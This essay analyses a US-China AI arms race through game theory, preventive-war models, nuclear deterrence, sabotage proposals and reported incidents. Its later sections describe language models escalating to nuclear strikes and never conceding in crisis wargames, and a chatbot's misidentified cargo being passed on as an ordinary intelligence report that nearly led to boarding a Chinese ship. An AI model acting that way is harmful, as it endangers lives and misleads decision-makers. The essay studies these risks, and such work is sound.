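The strongest evidence of an arms race is what each government does because of the other. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, citing their military uses. China has spent heavily on making its own, though it started before the restrictions. In his memo, Hegseth demands speed, and Chinese military writers expect AI to decide future battles.

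American politicians describe the contest in the same terms. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

The first argument against calling this an arms race is that China does not appear to be racing to build superintelligence. In a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz finds that the Communist Party treats AI as one of many priorities and is mostly interested in particular applications. The AI Plus plan, which sets targets for spreading AI through the economy, fits that description. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the American commission had cited no evidence that China was pursuing AGI to gain a decisive advantage. However, Mateusz wrote in early 2025, and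 a government that wanted superintelligence might not announce it.

The United States has not consistently behaved as if it were in an arms race either. Rendall and colleagues note that it has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. During the Cold War, by contrast, the United States never sold missiles to the Soviet Union. Some supporters of the chip sales argue that they keep China dependent on American technology, but that argument would also fit a commercial contest.

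China also has far less computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. In November 2026 Epoch AI put that at about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. According to Epoch AI, an American site already had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, and the capacity of the world's largest site has doubled every seven months since. Horinger should reach 141,000 in early 2028, still fewer than the 200,000 that Colossus 1 had in February 2025.

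The difference in chip production is even larger. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and gets nearly three times as much computing from each gigabyte. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia roughly 200 times as much total computing. For 2028, the estimates are 11 times as much memory and 9 times as much computing per gigabyte, or about 100 times as much in total.

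These numbers are better evidence of China's capabilities than of its intentions. A state can be losing a race it is trying to win, especially if its rival is restricting its supplies. But the numbers do make it less likely that China is close to building superintelligence first, which is the fear behind the proposed American project.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argues that talk of a race has partly created it. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he calls the story of a Chinese bid for superintelligence and lasting dominance "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of them probably believe it, but technology companies also benefit because they can cite a foreign threat to argue for subsidies and against regulation. The story could still be true even if the people promoting it benefit from it. His argument also concerns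 only superintelligence, so it leaves open whether the US and Chinese militaries are competing over drones and targeting software.

Rendall and colleagues also observe that AI lacks the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. This is less true since the encryption findings, because companies and officials kept them quiet for months and still withhold the methods. An arms race may therefore be starting in codebreaking and military AI, while the contest over superintelligence remains mostly commercial and mostly American.

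### Why AI strength is hard to count

AI strength is harder to compare than naval strength was in 1909, when a naval attaché could count battleships and measure their guns. Analysts first have to choose what to measure, and their choice can change the result.

Horinger's 170 megawatts are about 18% of the 946 megawatts that Epoch AI estimated for Colossus 2 in September. Its computing capacity is 7% of Colossus 2's, because Huawei's chips do less computation per watt. On the Arena leaderboard, the gap between the best American and Chinese models was only 2.7%. The Stimson Center thinks China may be ahead in deployment. Officials in both countries can use these comparisons to argue for a bigger budget, the Americans by citing the leaderboard and deployment, and the Chinese by citing power and computing capacity.

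Each measure also has its own errors. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of Horinger from satellite images, cooling equipment and what is known about chip supplies. The usual unit, the H100-equivalent, is a chip's top speed divided by that of an H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cautions against relying on speed alone. A fast chip may spend much of its time waiting for data if its memory or connections to other chips are slow. Smuggled chips and rented foreign data centres are even harder to count, and nobody outside a company can test a model it has not released.

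Even a perfect count of a state's chips would not show how it uses them. A state can use the same data centre to design medicines and search for software flaws on the same day, and satellite images would not reveal the switch. In Jervis's terms, other states cannot tell attack from defence, so cautious planners assume the worst.

### How a mistaken belief can start a race

In the stag hunt described earlier, each navy rushes once it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to rush. Suppose both intend to test, and each thinks the other is 30% likely to rush. A false report then raises the south's estimate to 60%, so the south rushes. The north sees this and rushes too. The report was wrong when it arrived, but the north's behaviour now seems to confirm it.

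Officials may also overlook the possibility of restraint. A 1903 British army memo discussed whether to build a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan. According to the memo, Britain would be much worse off if only Russia built one, and if both built, Britain would have spent a lot of money but otherwise be no worse off. The memo therefore favoured building. Jervis, who reprints the passage, observes that the memo never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

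Six years later, British ministers feared that Germany was secretly speeding up its construction of battleships. The government was divided over whether to order four or six new ones, but after a public campaign with the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait", it ordered eight. The secret German surge never came, so the scare, like the missile gap of the late 1950s, led a government to build weapons in response to ones that didn't exist.

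Mateusz warns that a national American project to build superintelligence might trigger the race it was meant to win. Advocates of racing usually reply that China will race whatever the United States does. If they are right, the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, and the United States gains nothing by holding back. If China would hold back as long as the United States did, it is a stag hunt, and American talk of a race could do real damage. Once both countries are racing, their behaviour is consistent with either game, so it is easiest to investigate which one they are in before they start.

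Mateusz adds that both sides might race for a decisive advantage that neither can achieve. They would then spend years arming themselves and frightening each other, and end up in a standoff like the Cold War, but with stronger weapons.

### Whether arms races cause wars

In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace published a study of 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. Of the 28 disputes that came during an arms race, 23 led to war (82%), compared with 3 of the other 71 (4%).

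Critics objected that Wallace had split the two world wars into many separate disputes between pairs of states, so a few enormous wars dominated the result. Paul Diehl repeated the analysis in 1983 with a different measure of arms races and counted each large war once. Only a quarter of the disputes that followed a build-up by both sides led to war, and 10 of the 13 wars in his data began without such a build-up. Later studies, including Susan Sample's, again found that build-ups on both sides made war more likely. But the link looks much weaker after 1945, perhaps because nuclear weapons made great powers more careful.

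None of these studies can easily separate cause from effect. States that expect a war buy weapons for it, so arms races would often come before wars even if they never caused any. The Cold War arms race was enormous and lasted for decades without a direct war between the main rivals. Arms races seem to be a warning sign and probably add some risk, mostly between states that are already hostile.

The naval race between Britain and Germany shows how indirect the connection between an arms race and a war can be. Germany began its build-up in 1898. In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, a battleship so much stronger than earlier ones that it devalued Britain's own large lead in older ships, and both countries started building the new type. By 1912 Britain was clearly winning, and Germany began to shift money to its army. The war in 1914 began with a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia,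 not with a clash at sea.

The naval race helped make Britain and Germany enemies, and it gave Britain a reason to settle its colonial disputes with France and Russia, its later allies in the war. But the two fleets did not rush to attack each other when war came. As Jervis explains, submarines, mines and coastal guns made such an attack hopeless, so each navy prepared to defend itself. The armies, however, believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation and gain an advantage the other could never overcome. That belief, more than the number of battleships, made the crisis of 1914 so hard to stop.

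## Attacking a rival before it gets ahead

In 1914, generals worried about losing a few days, while Germany's political leaders also worried about the years ahead, because Russia's military power was growing and they expected this to continue. That gave them a reason to risk war sooner rather than later, which is the motive for a preventive attack. If AI can shift power between states even faster, it could give governments the same motive.

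### Why a rising state cannot buy peace

War destroys lives and wealth, so two rational governments should be able to find a deal that leaves both better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gives several reasons they sometimes fail, including the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger may sincerely promise to treat its rival well, but nobody can hold it to that promise once it has the power to demand more. The rival knows this and may attack while it still has a good chance of winning.

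Unlike the security dilemma, this problem can arise even when the two states understand each other's motives perfectly. The declining state need not expect an invasion. In Fearon's words, it "fears the peace it will have to accept". Russia could have promised in 1914 not to press Austria-Hungary in the Balkans, but the promise would have given little assurance, because a stronger Russia would have got its way there without fighting. Fearon doubts that this problem alone caused the war. German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down, but their fear of its growth made them more willing to risk war.

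### A prize worth 1 a year

Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1 a year for ten years, such as the revenue from a canal. If they fight, the winner takes the whole prize from then on, but the war destroys a tenth of its value. One state is declining, and has a 50% chance of winning if it fights in the first year and a 20% chance after that.

The declining state can expect 0.5 × 10 × 0.9 = 4.5 from attacking at once. The rising state can expect the same from that war, so both would prefer to split the prize and get 5 each. But after the first year, the rising state could expect 0.8 × 9 × 0.9 = 6.48 from a war over the remaining 9. It will not settle for less, so it can credibly promise its rival at most 2.52. Even if it also gives up all of the first year's prize, which is worth 1, the declining state gets only 3.52 by waiting, less than the 4.5 it can expect from attacking.

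The declining state does even worse if its rival later takes all it can, leaving the declining state only what it could expect from fighting late (0.2 × 9 × 0.9 = 1.62). The table shows both cases for wars of different costs, assuming that the declining state gets the whole prize in the first year if it waits.

| Share of the prize that war destroys | Attack now | Wait, and the rival is generous | Wait, and the rival takes all it can |
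|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5 | 3.52 | 2.62 |
| 30% | 3.5 | 4.96 | 2.26 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 6.4 | 1.9 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 9.28 | 1.18 |

A nuclear war belongs in the last row of the table, or below it. In that case, the declining state does better to accept its decline, whatever terms its rival demands. In the middle rows, whether it does better to attack depends on how the rival would use its strength.

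Powell (2006) gives a general condition for patient states and a prize that lasts indefinitely. A preventive attack is worthwhile if the fall in the declining state's chance of winning, multiplied by the share of the prize that survives a war, is greater than the share that war destroys. In the example, the chance falls by 0.3 and war destroys 0.1 of the prize, so the condition is met because 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 is more than 0.1. If a nuclear war would destroy 0.9 of the prize, the condition is not met, because 0.3 × 0.1 is only 0.03. In this version, the declining state makes the offers and so gets the better terms. If war would destroy more than half the prize, no shift in power is large enough to make attacking worthwhile.

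All this assumes that the victim of an attack can strike back with its nuclear weapons. Superintelligence matters so much to the argument because some people think it could remove that ability.

### Whether superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence depends on a second strike, the ability to destroy an attacker's cities even after being hit first. The nuclear powers put some weapons on submarines and mobile launchers because an enemy would struggle to find them all at once. Rendall and colleagues describe two ways some analysts think advanced AI could end this protection. It might locate every submarine and launcher, or make missile defence so good that nothing gets through. Either capability would give its owner a decisive advantage.

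Fearon replied to such claims in an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy submarines, launchers, bombers and buried stores at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody can rehearse. If there are 100 hidden weapons and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance that at least one survives is still 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and one is enough to destroy a city. The defender can also add decoys, or move its submarines to lakes such as Superior or Baikal, where no enemy ship can follow.

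This calculation assumes that each weapon survives or fails independently, but a cyberattack on the network that carries launch orders could disable many at once. Fearon answers that states can cut these systems off from outside networks and combine encryption with random codes printed on paper. Such codes need not depend on the mathematics in which Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in December. He also expects an attack on communications to work only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons.

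A simpler flaw in missile defence is that a nuclear bomb does not have to arrive by missile. Russia's worries about American defences seem to have contributed to its work on Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo. A desperate state could also smuggle bombs into its rival's cities, much as criminals smuggle drugs. Fearon therefore thinks that even enormous economic growth from AI would not let one nuclear power safely conquer another. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7% as many people as the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

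He concedes that a state that fears losing its second-strike capability will build more weapons, which carries its own dangers, and that AI could help win wars over stakes smaller than national survival. He also concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders, though he considers this fanciful.

Timing is the weakest part of his case. A navy needs years to build new submarines, and a sudden jump in AI might leave it only months. But the attacker would face delays too, because it would have to build the sensors and interceptors its AI designed. A decisive advantage over a nuclear power would therefore probably require a breakthrough that works mainly through software, or one that the other side fails to notice for years.

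By contrast, an article from the Australian think tank Lowy Institute argues that a lead in AGI would be nearly permanent and losing the race would be fatal, so mutual deterrence breaks down and each side has a reason to launch an unsafe system first. That follows only if losing really is fatal, which Fearon denies for any state whose nuclear weapons would survive. But governments act on what they believe, and Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher who also wrote for Kreps and colleagues' collection, argues that leaders' expectations about AGI matter more for stability than how soon it arrives or what it can do.

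### A race that may defeat itself

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, treats the race as a trust dilemma and argues that the belief that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage is a reason not to race. If superintelligence would let one state overpower the rest, its rivals have a strong reason to attack before that state finishes building it. Racing also makes the winner more likely to lose control of its AI. If the winner keeps control, whoever commands the system may have enough power to undermine democracy at home. If superintelligence would not bring a decisive advantage, the main reason to race disappears.

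Katzke and Futerman's argument leaves out a middle case, in which a lead in AI brings large gains in economic growth or conventional forces, but not large enough for a rival to start a nuclear war to prevent them. A government that wanted only that kind of lead could race without much fear of attack. The argument therefore works best against people who promise that the winner will dominate the world.

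### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang propose using the same fear to create stability. States would sabotage any rival's aggressive bid for dominance through AI, and the threat of sabotage would deter them all from trying. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. The sabotage could begin with secret tampering and escalate to cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, with missiles as a last resort.

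*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, separates this proposal's claim that great powers are already in this situation, whether they like it or not, from its claim that they should strengthen it. A reader can accept the first claim and still think that open threats would make matters worse. The paper also points out that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects, because Russia has no other way to compete.

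RAND researchers have been among the proposal's main critics, starting with Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes replacing threats of attack with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

Detection is a serious obstacle. Suppose 10 of 200 large AI projects are bids for superintelligence. A rival's spies recognise 80% of those bids, but they also mistake 10% of the ordinary projects for bids. They would report 8 real bids and 19 ordinary projects, so if the rival sabotaged every project on the list, about 70% of its attacks would hit the wrong target. Each mistake would look to the victim like an unprovoked attack.

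The states would also need a red line at which sabotage begins. A nuclear test is unmistakable, but AI improves in many small steps and no single event marks the start of a bid for dominance. Mueller adds that a precise red line encourages a rival to go right up to it, when a vague threat might have kept it further away. Leaders also dislike promising in advance to attack.

Sabotage may not work, because a developer can store copies of a model in several places and its researchers still know how they built it. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded its nuclear programme in secret. An attack small enough to deny will usually achieve little, whereas one large enough to cripple a national AI programme is hard to hide and could start a war. The saboteur may want only a delay, and a few months could be enough to open negotiations, but the victim could also use that time to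 move its work underground.

Retaliation in kind may not deter sabotage either. A state that is losing the race might gladly lose its own AI programme in return for destroying the leader's, which Mueller compares to trading a rook for a queen in chess.

### Who would attack whom

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge the chance of a preventive war to be low in absolute terms. They think a state trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI is somewhat more likely to start one than a state trying to prevent a monopoly, contrary to the usual fear that the state behind in the race will attack the leader.

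This fits the commitment problem. A state that alone has AGI is the declining state in the example, because it is at the height of its power and can expect rivals to catch up. Its AI might also make a war cheaper for it to fight. According to the RAND version of the study, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, the danger is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth, decisive military advantages and a lasting reward for being first. Other factors in the study are the costs of an attack, how well it would work, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway.

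The historical record is somewhat reassuring. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union, although some Americans urged it to. It considered attacking China's nuclear sites before the first Chinese test in 1964, but again held back. Israel did bomb reactors in Iraq and Syria, but neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons. These few cases suggest that governments attack rising rivals when they think they would lose little by doing so, as the model predicts.

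Beliefs about AI could still change that calculation. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised a simulated American government during an AI crisis. Those who believed in a first-mover advantage urged more aggressive responses. Participants faced no real consequences for their advice, so the exercises are better evidence of how people reason than of what a president would do. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 rather than let Soviet missiles stay in Cuba.

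China may not want to attack. Mueller suggests that its leaders could let American companies make the breakthroughs, copy them through espionage and then put them to better use. Bombing the laboratories would destroy what they hoped to copy. The copying strategy would suit a government whose AI Plus plan is mostly about adopting AI.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to prepare for any outcome rather than depend entirely on winning the AGI race. The country would build an AI industry that can survive attacks and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons. If that worked, a rival would gain less by attacking the United States, and coming second would do the country less harm.

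### Taiwan's chip plants

Taiwan is the most likely place for a war between the United States and China. China claims it as its territory, and it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. American AI companies depend on those chips, while export controls keep China from buying many of the best ones. A blockade of Taiwan or an attack on its chip plants would therefore hurt the United States more than China in a race for superintelligence.

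The effect would be slow, though, because chips already in data centres would keep working. Suppose the United States has 100 units of computing power and adds 100 a year, all from Taiwan, while China has 10 and adds 10 a year from its own plants. After three years the United States would have 400 units and China 40. If the Taiwanese plants stopped at the start, the United States would still have only 100 units after three years, and its lead would be two and a half times instead of ten. Closing the plants would therefore be a poor way to stop an American project that was months from success.

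Capturing the plants would probably not help China much either. They rely on Dutch machines, foreign parts and skilled engineers, and could soon stop running without them. China would also lose the chips it still buys from Taiwan. But the United States is building chip plants at home. If Chinese leaders wanted to use Taiwan's plants as leverage, they would have to act before the new American plants made Taiwan less important, which is another version of the commitment problem.

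AI could also matter in a war over Taiwan that began for other reasons. Fearon thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific early on. He still expects AI to favour defenders overall, because attackers have to expose themselves to take ground. Mueller warns that either side might strike the other's AI industry to weaken or coerce its opponent. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during a war that was not about AI.

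### Whether faster progress would be safer

The political scientist Sarah Kreps, in her essay for the same collection, argues that faster progress toward AGI could make relations between the great powers steadier. She thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when governments have to guess at one another's capabilities and intentions, and faster progress would shorten it. The United States and the Soviet Union faced similar uncertainty between 1945 and 1962 and went through repeated crises, including those over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Once developed, AGI could simulate a blockade or a round of sanctions and warn leaders how the other side was likely to interpret it.

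Her argument addresses private information, the other main cause of war in Fearon's 1995 article. States hide their strengths and bluff about their resolve, so they misjudge what their rivals will fight over. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had about an even chance. Japan could not prove its strength without giving away its plans. Better forecasts might have made Russia more willing to compromise.

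But they would not solve the commitment problem, in which both sides already agree about who is getting stronger. A faster shift in power makes that problem worse. In the ten-year example with a war that does little damage, suppose the declining state's chance of winning fell from 50% to 20% evenly over nine years instead of one. Its expected payoff from waiting would then be 4.78, even if the rival later took all it could, compared with 4.5 from attacking at once, so the same loss of power would no longer justify a war. Seeing the rival's progress clearly would calm a government that had overestimated it, but could alarm one that had not.

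Kreps's proposal also depends on governments being able to track each other's progress, for example through published test results and the size of data centres. She acknowledges that a state that opens up while its rival stays secretive may put itself at a disadvantage. Writing in 2025, she assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. AI has since advanced faster than that assumption implied, but without the openness her proposal needs, because companies keep their strongest models to themselves.

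## Faster decisions and war by mistake

Unlike in a preventive attack, the two navies in the strait ended up fighting without either government deciding that war was better than waiting. In the spring of 2026, an AI system's mistake nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship.

### The Chinese ship

During the war with Iran, American forces planned to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after receiving an intelligence report that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

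According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and aircraft took off. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the intelligence behind the report, found the mistake and called off the boarding, and the ship continued its voyage.

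The account rests on four unnamed CNN sources, and other outlets have repeated it without adding witnesses. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces a passage of CNN's text in which two sources describe the boarding party and two describe the aircraft, with one source describing both. One person called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, which could not find out what the ship was carrying. It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026), so outsiders cannot judge whether a better model would have avoided the error.

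"Almost started a war" is probably too strong. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed it for weeks, until an inspection in Saudi Arabia found no such chemicals. China was furious but did not fight. In 2001 an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided, killing the Chinese pilot, and China released the American crew after eleven days. A forced boarding in the middle of a war would have been more dangerous than the Yinhe affair, but both governments would still have had several chances to stop escalating. Intelligence services could also make this kind of mistake without AI, as they did with the Yinhe.

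### Which checks failed

The analyst had the first chance to catch the error, by comparing the chatbot's answer with the intelligence about the manifest. Using AI to write the report then made the error harder for others to notice. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says the report was formatted like any other and commanders treated it as accurate. Readers normally assume that a trained person has weighed the sources. A note saying that a chatbot had identified the cargo might have prompted commanders to check sooner. American military and intelligence organisations have no single standard for verifying AI output.

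Tracing the claim back to its source caught the error. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits the analyst with doing this, but CNN's own text credits officials who examined the analyst's report. The difference matters because people are worse at finding their own mistakes than other people's.

The officials also had time, because a cargo ship travelling at 15 knots covers about 28 kilometres in an hour and a boarding party has to get ready and reach it. If the chatbot had reported a missile launcher about to fire, aircraft might have attacked it before anyone asked where the report came from. Before the strike on the school in Minab, the databases did contain warnings, but commanders reportedly bypassed them to save time.

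Rivalry with China helps explain why American analysts have such tools. Officials say the United States must not fall behind in military AI in case it has to fight China. CNN's sources warned that pressure to produce intelligence faster could lead analysts to accept AI's conclusions without enough checking, and said similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. But none of the accounts describes this analyst as being in a hurry, and people also use chatbots because they are convenient.

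### How speed lets errors through

Suppose an armed force gets 20 false alarms a year and has 24 hours to check each one. Its staff find half of the remaining errors every six hours, so one-sixteenth remain after 24 hours, and the force acts on about one false alarm a year. A new AI system halves the number of false alarms to 10, but the force now tries to respond within an hour. About 89% of errors are still undetected after an hour of checking, so the force acts on almost nine false alarms a year, even though its warnings are more accurate.

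A second opinion helps less if it comes from the same model as the first. If two analysts each misjudge 5% of cargoes independently, they will both be wrong about the same ship in only 0.25% of cases. If both rely on one chatbot, they could both be wrong in almost 5% of cases, and the second report would seem to confirm the first. The American habit of letting each organisation choose its own AI tools makes common standards harder to set, but makes identical mistakes less likely.

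Errors can also grow when two automated systems react to each other, as trading programs did in the Flash Crash and the two navies' systems did in the strait. If each system responds within two seconds, ten responses take at most 20 seconds. People might take days to make the same ten responses, which would give either side time to call the other.

A state might nevertheless automate its response to make a threat more believable. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* describes how Michael Horowitz, whose theory of military innovation was discussed earlier, reimagined the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In his version, the American ships blockading Cuba have autonomous weapons that fire on any Soviet ship that crosses the line. If Soviet leaders believe this, they know that crossing means a fight and that only they can prevent it, like a driver in a game of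 chicken who sees the other driver throw the steering wheel out of the window.

Horowitz sees a problem in convincing an opponent that software controls the weapons. In his imagined version of the Cuban Missile Crisis, Soviet leaders could not have seen from outside whether software or a captain controlled the American ships' guns, and might have thought the Americans were bluffing. The software could also malfunction and fire at a ship that had stopped. In the real crisis, President Kennedy gave both sides more time by letting a Soviet tanker, the Bucharest, pass through the blockade without being boarded, whereas the ships in Horowitz's scenario would have fired on it.

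### Language models in nuclear crises

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested how five language models behave in a crisis. In each simulation, a single model played the leaders of eight rival fictional countries. All five models escalated at least some of the time, in ways that were hard to predict. Those models are now far out of date.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The models played 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear superpowers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each pair met six times, and each model played one game against itself. The crises ranged from a test of an alliance to a threat to a regime's survival.

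In every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's action, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, described in words without numbers. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more violent one. The side whose action was replaced knew about the accident, but its opponent saw only the result.

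At least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game. The table gives the share of games in which each model went further:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of its games against itself, so the last column represents one case for Gemini and two for GPT-5.2. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war by the fourth turn of a crisis about fear of a first strike. Both of GPT-5.2's cases were accidents. In one, it was about to run out of turns and chose several tactical nuclear strikes "strictly limited to military targets". This choice was already so extreme that the simulated accident turned it into an all-out nuclear attack.

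In 329 turns, no model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action the models took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of their choices. Payne suggests that training may have made giving in harder for models to learn than escalating, or that they treated every concession as ruinous to their reputation.

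GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in all of those games, compared with 17% of its games without one. On a scale where all-out nuclear war is 1,000, the median of the highest level it reached in each game rose from 175 to 900. Claude's median was about 850 with or without a deadline. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so Payne cannot fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the story. A deadline meant that whoever was behind at the end had lost for good, but it did not give the models less time to think. The pressure was therefore closer to the motive for a preventive attack than to that on an officer with two seconds to decide.

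### Human players and real crises

Payne's games had no human players, so they cannot show whether people would have been more careful under the same rules. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared language models with teams of national security experts, 214 people in all. Both advised an American president in a fictional crisis with China, set in 2026. The president's priorities, in order, were to protect American service members' lives, limit damage to an aircraft carrier's group of ships, and avoid escalation.

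The players first recommended a response and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. They then learned that the weapon had not performed as intended, and had to respond to a China that was randomly assigned to want either escalation or the status quo. People and models broadly agreed on what to do but differed on many individual actions. Payne describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts, very sensitive to how the scenario was described, and unable to adjust properly to different kinds of opponent. The models were from the same generation as Rivera's, so the difference may not be the same today.

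Neither people nor models face real consequences in a game. A model may treat a nuclear crisis in a prompt as a story, and stories about nuclear crises tend to escalate. Some of Payne's leaders also had profiles that described them as risk-takers. Most importantly, no government is known to let a language model choose between surrender and nuclear war. The analyst in the ship incident used one to identify cargo and write a report, and an error in that routine work led to aircraft taking off.

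The games are more useful as a warning about testing. An armed force that tested GPT-5.2 only in games without deadlines would have seen it play cautiously and lose every game against the other models by doing too little. The force would have had no reason to expect nuclear strikes from the same model in a different scenario. If models seldom suggest concessions, the list of options a model gives a leader may also omit the one that would end the crisis. A human adviser could add it if the leader still has time to ask.

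### AI and the decision to use nuclear weapons

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to reach its target. By the time a warning reaches a president, perhaps ten minutes remain to decide whether to launch before the missiles arrive. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system signaled the launch of five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported it as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. He was right, and sunlight on clouds had probably triggered the alarm. Petrov used knowledge about how wars start that was not built into the warning system, though another officer might have passed the alarm on.

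The Soviet Union went on to automate part of its nuclear command. Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, entered service in 1985 to guarantee retaliation even if an attack killed the country's leaders. The leaders could switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and it lost contact with the General Staff, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would fly across the country, broadcasting launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners considered a version without the officers and rejected it. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said Perimeter still existed.

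Perimeter needed no AI, and it may have made a hasty launch less likely. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, argued that a leader who received an uncertain warning could switch the system on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. Without it, the leader might have launched at once for fear of losing the chance to retaliate. But the Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, so it could not deter the Americans. A fault in its sensors during a crisis would also have left the decision to a handful of officers who had no one to consult.

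Several nuclear powers have promised to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use them. Russia joined neither statement. Both are political promises rather than treaties, and neither lets one state inspect another's systems.

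The word "informing" makes the 2022 pledge much stronger than the one from 2024. People decided to intercept the Chinese ship, but the AI had affected what they believed, so a rule that required only a human decision would have changed nothing. In nuclear command, the equivalent danger would be a president who has full control of the launch order but only a few minutes to question a false warning that is well written and confidently worded.

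### How smaller wars draw in great powers

The Chinese ship was in danger because of a war in which China was not fighting. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that researchers on AI and war have paid too little attention to such conflicts, which include civil wars, proxy wars and wars between a great power and a weaker state. They break the direct route from a smaller war to a great-power war into four factors:

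chance per year = W × I × E × (1 − D)

W is the number of smaller wars a year, I is the share that draw in great powers on opposing sides, E is the share of those that come under pressure to escalate, and D is the share of wars under that pressure that the great powers de-escalate.

The paper gives no values, but invented ones show how the factors combine. With five new wars a year, I at 20%, E at 5% and D at 90%, the chance is 0.5% a year. If faster weapons and worse information doubled E to 10% and lowered D to 80%, the chance would rise to 2%. The fall in D matters so much because it doubles the rate of failed crisis management, which is what leads to war, from 10% to 20%.

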